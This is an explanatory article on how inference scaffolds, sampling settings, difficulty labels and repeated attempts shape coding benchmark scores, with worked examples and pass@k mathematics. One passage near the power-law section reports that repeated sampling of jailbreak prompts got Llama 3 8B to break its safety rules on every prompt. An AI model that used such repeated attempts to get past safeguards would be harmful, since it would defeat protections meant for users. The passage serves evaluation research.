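# How inference scaffolds change coding benchmark scores: sampling, selection, decomposition and cost

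## Coding scores and the software around the model

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems, each with tests that automatically check a submitted program. AI companies and researchers use coding benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually publish one percentage for each model. But a model only produces text. Other software, called the scaffold, has to send it the problem and extract a program from the reply. The scaffold may also run the program, ask the model again, or choose among several replies. Changing the scaffold can raise or lower the percentage even when the model stays the same.

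### From a problem statement to a pass rate

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses the problem "Backspace" to illustrate AlphaCode, DeepMind's early system for contest programming. The problem comes from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, and the paper describes it as medium difficulty.

The statement gives two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right, but may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program reads many such pairs and, for each one, prints YES if the typist can end up with exactly t and NO otherwise.

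A correct solution compares the strings s and t from right to left. If the current letters match, it moves one letter left in both. If they differ, it skips two letters in s, because pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter also deletes the letter before it. If every letter of t has a match, the answer is YES.

Contest problems include public tests in the statement, which anyone may use while solving. Backspace has four public pairs. The judge decides whether a submission counts using only a much larger set of hidden tests. The table shows the public pairs and one hidden pair, with the output of two plausible but wrong programs.

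| s | t | Test | Correct answer | Program that drops one letter instead of two | Program that checks only whether s ends in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | public | YES | YES | YES |
| ababa | bb | public | NO | YES (wrong) | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | public | NO | NO | NO |
| aababa | ababa | public | YES | YES | YES |
| wlclsnht | ct | hidden | YES | YES | NO (wrong) |

The drop-one program fails on a public pair, so running the public tests reveals the mistake. The "ends in t" program passes all four public pairs and fails only when the judge runs it.

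The scaffold sends the model the problem statement as text. Models process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. AlphaCode had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the program.

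A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model has reached the point in Backspace where the program must drop either "2" letters or "1", that the score for "2" is higher by one, and that every other token has a negligible chance. At temperature 1, the model picks the correct token, "2", 73% of the time, so about a quarter of the programs that get this far will contain the drop-one mistake. It picks "2" 88% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 62% of the time at temperature 2. A whole program takes many such draws, and each one changes the probabilities for everything after it, so two calls with identical text can return very different programs, one right and one wrong.

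Whoever runs the test chooses the temperature. The research group Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that evaluators use to run the same science quiz, and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the output should be repeatable, but often it isn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to the way servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to swap two tokens with nearly equal scores.

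After the scaffold submits a program, the judge runs it on the hidden tests. Backspace has over a hundred hidden tests, and the program must pass every one within two seconds and 256 MB of memory. The pass rate is the share of a benchmark's problems for which the submitted program passes all hidden tests.

Passing a benchmark's tests is good evidence that a program is correct, but not proof. From each of several benchmarks, Li and colleagues took 50 problems for which a model had written a passing program, and read one such program per problem. On HumanEval, a widely used set of short exercises, 30% of the programs were wrong, compared with 60% on APPS, a larger collection. For their own benchmark, they generated extra tests and removed problems that had too few, which cut the share of wrong programs from 62% to 4%.

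### What a scaffold does

A scaffold is the software that calls the model, sets the number of calls and the text sent in each, and turns the outputs into one submission. Many papers call it a "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how blurred the field's vocabulary has become. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, or scaffold, which lets a model act on a task, from the evaluation harness, which supplies the tasks and records and grades the runs.

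Five kinds of scaffold recur in work on coding. Applied to Backspace, they work like this:

- A single call sends the statement to the model once and submits the program in the reply.
- Best-of-N draws N independent programs, say 100, and a selector picks one to submit without access to the hidden tests, for example by taking any program that gets the four public pairs right.
- Decomposition asks separately for a function that answers YES or NO for one pair and for the code that reads the input and prints the answers, then joins the parts.
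- A repair loop runs the program on the public pairs and, if one comes out wrong, sends the program and the failing pair back to the model with a request for a correction.
- A tool-using agent offers the model actions such as writing a file or running a command, carries out whichever action the reply asks for, returns the result, and continues until a reply contains no further action.

The scaffolds handle the two wrong programs in the table differently. With a single call, either program is submitted to the judge and fails. Best-of-N with a public-test filter rejects the drop-one program, and a repair loop sends it back for correction. Neither catches the "ends in t" program, since it passes every test they have. Decomposition leaves that mistake inside the function for one pair unless the scaffold tests the function separately. An agent can catch it by comparing the program's results with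 those of a slow program that tries every combination of key presses on short strings (256 combinations for the eight letters of "wlclsnht"), but the model has to think of doing this.

AlphaCode used best-of-N sampling on a huge scale. Li and colleagues drew up to a million programs per problem, and filtering on the public tests removed about 99% of them. They grouped the remaining programs by behaviour and submitted at most ten. Any single sample was nearly always wrong, so most of the system's design concerned sampling, filtering and selection rather than the model itself.

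Scaffolds of the same kind also differ in their settings. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) include among the harness's decisions how to build the model's input, handle tool calls, read the model's output, retry and stop. Backspace requires at least the following choices.

The prompt may or may not include the time limit, and it can ask for Python or C++. AlphaCode asked for half its programs in each language and added random topic tags and difficulty ratings to the problem statement to make the programs more varied. The model may get one attempt or a thousand. Feedback may be only the words "wrong answer", or it may include the failing test's input and expected output, which are far more useful for a repair. The run may stop at the first program that passes the public tests, after a fixed number of rounds, or at a spending limit.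 On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of larger software tasks, some models ran with a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while the others had 250 turns and no cap.

All of this lies outside the model, and so does memory. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the scaffold puts back into its input. In the fifth round of a repair loop, the model can deliberately avoid repeating its first four mistakes only if the scaffold has included them in the input.

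### Reasoning inside a single call

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. On Backspace, a model might start from the "ends in t" rule, work through a small example by hand, find that the rule fails, and move on to a better one. Like a repair loop, this uses extra computation at answer time, but it all happens within one call, without running a program or receiving new information from outside.

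Callers can often adjust how long a model reasons. Anthropic's system card for its November 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 lists "extended thinking" and an "effort" parameter among the model's own characteristics, but the caller still chooses the setting, so two evaluators can use the same model and scaffold and get different scores. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name this setting as one of the variables that benchmark reports leave under-specified. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard for software engineering tasks, reported that high-effort reasoning nearly doubled the share of tasks that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B resolved, compared with its standard configuration.

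Outsiders can't always tell the model's reasoning from the scaffold. A vendor can sample several answers in parallel behind one request and return only one of them. This is best-of-N sampling, but the user sees a single call, and a benchmark table would credit the result to the model. Conversely, a product under one model's name sometimes uses a second model for part of the work. According to SWE-rebench, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for certain actions, and the benchmark's maintainers suspect that this affects Claude Code's place in their ranking. A workable convention is to count whatever happens behind the vendor's model interface as the model and whatever calls that interface as the scaffold, but this sorts cases by what outsiders can see rather than by what the software does.

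### One model name, several scores

According to Anthropic, evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". Gorinova and colleagues conclude that comparing two leaderboard entries means comparing two systems, not two models. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often influences the score more than the model does, but they limit that claim to long tasks with many steps of tool use and to models of similar strength. The claim doesn't cover short contest problems like Backspace, and evidence about agents is not enough to determine how much a scaffold matters for them.

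The best-known example from Zhang and colleagues comes from SWE-Bench Pro. Its public set has 731 tasks, which require a bug fix or a new feature in a real codebase. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. A task counts as solved only if the new tests pass and the tests that passed before still do. Scale Labs gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 45.9%, plus or minus 3.6 points, with SWE-Agent, a research scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report 55.4% for the same model with Claude Code. The gap is 9.5 points, or about 70 tasks if both runs covered the whole public set. Zhang and colleagues also report that the six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another under Scale's scaffold.

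The 9.5-point difference is an uncertain measure of what a better scaffold adds, because the higher score is less reliable than the lower one. Zhang and colleagues took the higher score from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, and Quesma (2026) marks it as self-reported in a chart of SWE-Bench Pro results. Other runs of the same model scored between the two. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports 49.75% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the 731 public tasks. Joobandi works for Augment Code, which sells a competing agent and had a reason to prefer a low score for Claude Code, though no obvious reason to run the test badly. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports 51.4% with a plain scaffold that provided only a command line. Anthropic itself reported 51.6%.

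The plain command line scored higher than one of the two Claude Code results and lower than the other. Those two results differ by 5.65 points, despite using the same model and nominally the same scaffold. Differences in Claude Code version, effort setting, or time or turn limits, as well as chance, could each have contributed to the gap, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

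## What a difficulty level means

A difficulty level is a group of benchmark problems labelled as similarly hard. Most coding benchmarks have three or four levels. Scores by level matter when evaluating scaffolds because a scaffold can only help on problems that the model sometimes fails. But benchmarks don't share a definition of "hard", so the same contest problem can be labelled hard in one and easy in another.

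### How problems get their labels

The simplest way to assign difficulty levels is to reuse the scales of the websites that published the problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) merged several such scales into three bands. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, suit programmers with one or two years of experience. Interview problems resemble the questions in technical job interviews, and competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests. For problems from Kattis, which has a numerical scale, the cut-offs between bands were 3 and 5. Each site has its own scale, so two interview problems from different sites may not be equally hard.

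*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) also started from the websites' labels and ratings. It keeps adding new contest problems so that evaluators can limit a model's test to problems published after its training. From two of its three sources it took only contests for less experienced programmers, and it left out problems that were probably too difficult for even the best models of the time. Its hard problems are therefore much easier than the hardest ones top contestants face.

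Codeforces, the site that Backspace comes from, rates problems and contestants on one scale. A contestant with rating r should solve a problem with rating d during the contest with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400))

A contestant with the same rating as a problem has a 50% chance of solving it, and one rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance. The ratings are based on people's results, but researchers choose the cutoffs between difficulty bands. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a harder benchmark developed with olympiad medallists, uses cutoffs of 2,000 and 3,000. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) uses 1,400 and 1,900.

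| Codeforces rating of a problem | LiveCodeBench | Jha and Jha | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | hard | easy | easy |
| 1,700 | left out | medium | easy |
| 2,500 | left out | hard | medium |
| 3,200 | left out | hard | hard |

Contest divisions are coarser than ratings. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), which has four tiers. Bronze problems need no formal knowledge of data structures, while platinum problems may need specialised ones. A tier indicates which techniques a contestant should know, not how many contestants solved the problem. Shi and colleagues also say that USACO problems get harder every year, so a silver problem from 2012 is not equivalent to one from 2023.

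Contest records allow a more direct measure. For problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the share of submissions that passed by the share of teams that tried the problem, since teams tend to skip problems that look too hard. Problems that score at least 0.4 are easy, those that score at most 0.1 are hard, and the rest are medium. If half the submissions pass but only 60% of teams try, the problem scores 0.3 and counts as medium.

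Bug fixes in real software have no contest results, so for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, OpenAI used time estimates from software developers (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI, 2024). It asked them how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code would need to understand the problem and write a solution. The four bands are under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. The developers estimated these times, and nobody timed an engineer doing the tasks. According to Epoch AI, the estimates correlate well with the amount of code in the reference solution, but METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found them too optimistic. The estimates are also for an engineer who can find the solution, and OpenAI expects that a typical engineer would fail some of the tasks.

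### Where people and models differ

All these labels describe difficulty for people. Zheng and colleagues compared this with difficulty for models by treating each model as a contestant and calculating the rating that best fits its successes and failures. One of their examples concerns o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, and two kinds of algorithm, two-pointer solutions and segment trees. Two-pointer solutions move two positions through the data, as the Backspace solution does with s and t. A segment tree stores totals for nested stretches of a list, so a program can change one item and still find the total of any stretch quickly.

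The model did better on segment trees than on two pointers once problem difficulty is taken into account, although it solved only 37% of the segment-tree problems and 75% of the two-pointer problems. The segment-tree problems had an average rating of 2,629, and the two-pointer problems 1,777. Zheng and colleagues adjusted for this and found that the model performed like a contestant rated 2,495 on segment trees and 1,923 on two pointers. A contestant rated 1,923 has about a 2% chance of solving a problem rated 2,629.

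Segment-tree code is long but standard, and models have seen many examples of it in training. Most models did much worse on problems that depend on a fresh insight, such as game theory puzzles, where their ratings fell below 1,500. Two hard bands with the same average rating can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model if one is mostly segment-tree problems and the other is mostly game theory. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

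Human ratings may also become a worse guide over time to how hard problems are for models. Over successive contests, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2,300 to around 1,900. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organisers may have started choosing problems that models do badly on, to make cheating harder.

### What one average conceals

A benchmark's total score is the average of the pass rates in its difficulty bands, weighted by the number of problems in each band. The APPS test set has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems, so the interview band counts for 60% of the total. Suppose a model solves 90% of the introductory problems, 50% of the interview problems and 2% of the competition problems. Its total is 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 2, or about 48%. If the mix were 60% introductory, 30% interview and 10% competition, the same model would score about 69%.

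The mix of difficulty levels can also change within one benchmark. In May 2024 LiveCodeBench had 511 problems, of which 36% were easy, 40% medium and 24% hard. The version in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) has 1,055 problems, of which 33% are hard. The same model, with pass rates of 90% on easy problems, 50% on medium and 2% on hard, would score 53% on the older version and 46% on the newer one.

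So a change in the total has to be checked within each difficulty band. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33% of SWE-bench Verified. Verified's larger share of quick fixes doesn't fully explain the increase, because OpenAI found that pass rates averaged across several scaffolds also rose within each band. That rise is expected, since Verified leaves out tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

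Averages can hide the effect of a scaffold as well. If a single call already solves 98% of the easy problems, even a perfect scaffold can add only two points in that band. *SEMAG* (2026) compares two elaborate scaffolds, SEMAG and LPW, both using GPT-4o. They tie on easy problems at 86.7%. SEMAG solves 60.0% of medium problems and 47.5% of hard ones, while LPW solves 47.3% and 40.0%. With equal numbers of problems in the three bands, SEMAG would lead by 6.7 points overall. With 80% easy problems and 10% in each of the other bands, it would lead by 2.0 points, a gap that could easily be chance on a benchmark of a few hundred problems.

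### Points and odds

Percentage points are hard to compare across bands. A six-point rise from 90% to 96% removes more than half of the failures, while a three-point rise from 2% to 5% more than doubles the successes.

Odds put such changes on a common scale. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p), which is 9 for a pass rate of 90%, 1 for 50% and about 0.02 for 2%. If a scaffold multiplies the odds by k, the new pass rate is

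p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 2.72, a pass rate of 90% rises to 96%, 50% rises to 73%, and 2% rises to 5%. On the Codeforces scale, this is the same as gaining 174 rating points. The three changes look unequal in points, but the improvement in odds is identical. Its effect on the total depends on the mix:

| Easy / medium / hard problems | Total before | Total after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
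| 20% / 60% / 20% (as in APPS) | 48% | 64% | 16 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 69% | 80% | 11 |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 29% | 37% | 8 |

Points are the right measure of how many more tasks get solved with a scaffold, for example when someone is deciding whether it is worth its price. Odds are better for comparing how much a scaffold helps in different bands, or how much it helps weak and strong models.

The choice between measuring gains in points and in odds also matters with real results. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists scores by difficulty band for 88 runs, most of them with the same minimal scaffold. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, the pass rate rose from 88% to 98% on tasks of under 15 minutes and from 40% to 90% on tasks of one to four hours. The gain on the longer tasks was five times as large in percentage points but only about twice as large in odds, which rose roughly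 14-fold on the longer tasks and 7-fold on the short ones.

Odds are undefined at a pass rate of 100%, and just below it a single problem can change them a lot. A band's pass rate is also an average over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose it is 50% because the model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of the band and a 10% chance for each in the other half. Multiplying the odds on every problem by 2.72 then raises the pass rate to 60%, whereas it would rise to 73% if every problem had started at 50%. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, the pass rate doesn't change. A scaffold can therefore seem weaker in one band just because the problems there vary more in difficulty.

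### Labels based on models' failures

Researchers can also define difficulty without human labels, by calling a problem hard if models usually fail it. This definition is useful for studying repeated sampling, because the gains from sampling depend on how often a single attempt succeeds. But the method becomes circular when researchers use the same runs to label the problems and to measure the results.

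Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about 50 in one run, and a researcher labels those easy and the rest hard. In a second run with nothing changed, the model solves about half of each group, so its score rises from 0% to about 50% on the hard problems and falls from 100% to about 50% on the easy ones. If the researcher had switched scaffolds between the runs, the rise on the hard problems would have looked like an effect of the new scaffold. Using separate runs to label the problems removes this error. In comparisons between models, the labels should also come from models outside the comparison, because a set of problems chosen for one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage.

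Models may also fail a task because its tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports a check of the 138 tasks that models often failed, which were 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests. A hard level made up of these tasks would therefore consist mostly of tasks with flawed tests.

A milder circularity affects whole benchmarks. Jain and colleagues chose LiveCodeBench's upper limit on difficulty with the models of 2024 in mind, so scores were likely to approach the maximum as models improved. Wang and colleagues argue that OJBench is harder than LiveCodeBench because three models score lower on it, though they accept that this is only a rough measure of the difference.

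### Which bands still separate leading models

By September 2026, models had little room left to improve on several of these benchmarks. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) describes APPS and other fixed collections as largely saturated. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has stopped running SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench on new models for the same reason.

On SWE-bench Verified, the seven leading models in Vals AI's table score 96–98% on tasks of under 15 minutes, 94–97% on tasks of up to an hour, and 90–100% on tasks of one to four hours. The last range is the widest, but it amounts to a difference of only four tasks out of 42. All seven models solved all three tasks of over four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 did better on the one-to-four-hour tasks (100%) than on the shortest ones (97%), so the human time estimates no longer predict where it fails. The one-to-four-hour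 tasks still separate the leaders from slightly older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 at 74% and GPT 5.5 at 50%.

OpenAI's check found flawed tests in roughly 82 tasks, which also makes the top scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those with flawed tests. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they saw in training, because they know details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

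By spring 2025, LiveCodeBench's easy problems left almost no room for improvement. The three models that Wang and colleagues cite scored 98–100% on them, 73–76% on medium problems and 28–42% on hard ones. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), the best total is 90.5%, and the next two models are within about one point of it. If the mix of difficulties matches that of the 1,055-problem collection, the leader solved at least 71% of the hard problems, even if all its failures were on hard problems. The remaining differences between models are probably mostly on hard problems, but they are small. When Ivanova and colleagues ran models ten times each on three months of LiveCodeBench problems, the strongest models' Python scores varied by about two to four points between runs. Scores on a larger set would vary less, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

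Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro have more room to rise. In 2025 every model that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 0% on its hard band. By May 2026, according to Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a compilation of published scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached a rating of 2,887 and GPT-5 had reached 2,176. A contestant rated 2,887 has a 99% chance of solving a problem rated 2,000, a 90% chance at 2,500 and a 34% chance at 3,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore probably had little left to gain on the easy band, but the upper part of the medium band and the hard band could still separate models. Stronger models have come out since, so there may now be less room for improvement.

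Hard bands are difficult to use when they contain few problems, even if scores still have room to rise. USACO has only 21 platinum problems. Jha and Jha had 15 problems for each combination of algorithm type and difficulty, so each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved seven of the hard graph problems (47%) and three of the hard dynamic-programming problems (20%). The 95% confidence intervals run from about 25% to 70% and from 7% to 45%, so the difference could be due to chance. Jha and Jha also used at most three public tests per problem, which lets some wrong programs pass.

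*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that after a benchmark's scores level off, researchers can still use it to study efficiency, reliability and the relative importance of model and scaffold. In Vals AI's table for SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 are 0.6 points apart, but Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 cost $0.10.

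## Best-of-N sampling and pass rates at each difficulty level

A best-of-N scaffold can submit a correct program only if at least one of its N candidates is correct. Coverage, which most papers call pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent programs passes the hidden tests, regardless of whether the scaffold can identify which one. How fast coverage grows with k depends on how often a single attempt succeeds, so the same number of attempts has very different effects on easy, medium and hard problems.

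### Coverage of one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem in a single attempt with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its coverage is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of writing a correct program for Backspace on each attempt, its coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is 36% with two attempts and 89% with ten. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, meaning the scaffold sends the same text each time and passes nothing from one attempt to the next.

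Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate coverage from samples. The usual method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval and the early coding model Codex. They draw n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

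Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If two of ten programs are correct, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem to estimate coverage for up to 100 attempts. Drawing only k programs and checking whether any passes also gives the right estimate on average, but the result varies much more from run to run.

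The shortcut of putting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula gives estimates that are too low on average. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, instead of 78%. Suppose p is 50% and a researcher draws two programs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. Both programs fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% respectively, which average 62.5% when weighted by how often each case occurs. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%. The shortcut is biased because coverage rises more and more slowly as p increases, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

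### Three difficulty bands

On a hypothetical benchmark, a model solves each easy problem with probability 0.8, each medium problem with probability 0.2 and each hard problem with probability 0.01.

| Attempts | Easy (p = 0.8) | Medium (p = 0.2) | Hard (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

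The second attempt adds 16 points in both the easy and medium bands but only one in the hard band. By the tenth attempt, the easy band has gained 20 points, the medium band 69 and the hard band 9. Going from ten attempts to 100 adds 54 points in the hard band but only 11 in the medium band, which has little left to gain. The sixteenth attempt is the first to add more in the hard band than in the medium band, and after 166 attempts the hard band's total gain is also larger.

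The band that gains most therefore depends on N. For k attempts, the gain over a single attempt is largest at

p = 1 − k^(−1/(k − 1))

A scaffold that draws two programs per problem raises the pass rate most on problems that the model solves in 50% of single attempts. That figure falls to 23% for ten programs, 4.5% for 100 and 0.7% for 1,000.

The bands rank differently when the gain is measured in odds. Ten attempts multiply the odds of success by about 10 in the hard band and 33 in the medium band, although only a perfect selector would turn either increase into a higher score. A fixed gain in rating points would multiply the odds equally in every band, so repeated sampling doesn't act like one.

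### Averages and the problems behind them

The example assumes that all problems in a band are equally hard for the model, which is rarely true. In a band with an average success rate of 20%, the model might solve every problem 20% of the time, or it might always solve one problem in five and never solve the others. A single attempt gives the same score in both cases, but with ten attempts, coverage is 89% in the first case and still 20% in the second. If the model solves half the problems 38% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, coverage with ten attempts is 59%. For a given average, coverage is highest when all the problems are equally hard, so applying the formula to a band's average gives an upper limit on coverage.

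Real benchmarks can be close to the second case. In *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026), a model averaged 75.5% on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. In one run, it solved 223 of them (59%) on all 16 attempts and averaged 39.6% on the rest. If every task had a 75.5% pass rate, coverage after two attempts would be 94%. If the model always solves those 223 tasks, actual coverage is at most about 85%.

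Splitting a benchmark into difficulty bands corrects only part of this error. *AetherCode* (2025) presents 456 problems from leading school and university contests, in four difficulty bands. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved an average of 35.5% of them in one attempt and 46.6% in at least one of four attempts. The formula predicts 83% for four attempts when applied to the overall average. It predicts 68% when applied to each band separately and then combined, which is still 21 points too high. The remaining error suggests that difficulty varies widely within the bands.

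Whether a benchmark can show a scaffold's effect also depends on how its problems are spread across difficulty levels. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of individual problems in 25 benchmarks from many models' successes and failures. They prove that if a model improves only at difficulties where a benchmark has no problems, its score may not change, however often evaluators repeat the test. Ten attempts help most on problems that a model solves about 23% of the time in a single attempt, so a benchmark with few such problems will show little benefit from the extra attempts.

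### Why coverage curves look like power laws

On a single problem the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. At p = 0.5 it is 10% after about three attempts and 1% after about seven. Whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that for most of their tasks and models, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

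c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. This means that −log(c) is a power law in k: each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. When coverage is high, −log(c) is close to the share of problems still unsolved.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the failure rate can fall exponentially on each problem but follow a power law when averaged over all problems. A problem with a success rate of p per attempt has a (1 − p)^k chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share left unsolved is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. Each further tenfold reduction needs roughly ten times as many attempts, because the easier problems are solved quickly and most of those that remain have a success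 rate below about 1/k.

More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), with b now positive, −log(c) falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. The even spread has b = 1. At b = 0.5, more problems have p near zero, and ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share only about threefold. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage implies a distribution of this shape near p = 0.

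They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to make models break their safety rules. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts. Llama 3 8B broke its safety rules on every prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no long tail of resistant prompts, and its curve fell faster than a power law. The curve for the three-band benchmark above would also fall faster than a power law, because none of its problems has a success rate below 1%. The mathematics applies to any pass-or-fail task with the same distribution of success rates, although these data aren't from coding.

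Coverage can also depart from a power law in the other direction and level off below 100%. This happens when some tasks have tests that no reasonable program could pass, so their success rates are effectively zero.

Researchers can estimate the distribution of success rates from a moderate number of samples and use it to predict coverage with many more samples. On synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues used this method to estimate the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fit.

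More recent results show similarly slow growth. In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical proofs written in the proof-checking language Lean, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.1% with one attempt to 19.3% with 32. Each doubling of the number of attempts added about two to four percentage points. If all the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, 32 attempts would have solved about 82%. However, the attempts may not all have been independent, because the benchmark's solver can revise a failed proof over several turns.

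### Early results with hundreds or thousands of attempts

Chen and colleagues measured coverage by difficulty band in 2021, when they ran Codex on APPS:

| Attempts | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

Codex's pass rate on the introductory problems rose 16 points over the first 100 attempts and five more over the next 900. On the competition problems, it rose one point and then two more. Even the introductory problems were hard for Codex, but the harder problems still accounted for a larger share of the gains as the number of attempts grew.

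Brown and colleagues extended this work in 2024 to five sets of mathematics, proof and coding tasks. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem, using the same prompt and settings each time. On CodeContests, the contest problems collected for AlphaCode, the pass rate of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts.

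The best-known coding result in "Large Language Monkeys" comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes and other changes to real software. Each attempt was a complete agent run, in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct used an open-source scaffold to search and edit the code. Coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. If all the tasks had been equally hard, five attempts would have reached 58%.

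Brown and colleagues compare the 56% with the 43% scored by the best single-attempt system of the time, but the two figures measure different things. The 43% is the share of tasks that system solved with one submission each, while the 56% is the share for which at least one of 250 solutions passed the benchmark's own tests. A scaffold can't use those tests to choose which solution to submit.

Unreliable tests may also have affected the results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution. If a wrong solution has a 1% chance of passing such a test, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 will pass. But removing the affected tasks gave similar results, so unreliable tests don't account for most of the rise. In CodeContests, by contrast, the tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct for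 35 of the 122 problems that came with Python solutions.

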